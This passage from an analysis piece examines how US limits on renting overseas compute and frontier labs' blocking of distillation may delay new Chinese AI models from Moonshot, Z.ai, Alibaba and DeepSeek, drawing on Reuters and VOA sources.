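Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is the most exposed. It rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, according to an unnamed source in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report published in The Business Times. The company has released a major model about every six months and expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas access. Doubling the interval would add about three months to its average gap behind the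 frontier, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. The source expected the next model, Kimi K4, to slip to around the middle of 2027.

The leading labs have also been blocking distillation, which makes the test harder to interpret. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. One of Reuters' sources said such safeguards were part of the reason Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, was late, and that the computing rules could delay it into 2027. Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, built on an older and smaller model. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, but a source told Reuters that the company had turned to Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use.

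In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects blocks on distillation to slow updates to existing models first, because they affect post-training. He expects limits on renting compute to later hurt the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

Developers also differ in how much they rely on renting. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall further behind in 2027 than DeepSeek does, lost access to rented GPUs is the more likely cause, but if they all fall behind by about the same amount, the blocks on distillation are more likely to be responsible. The US rule's grace period for existing data centres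 runs until February, and Moonshot is looking for GPUs in Europe, so the rule's effect on new models may not be visible before the middle of the year.
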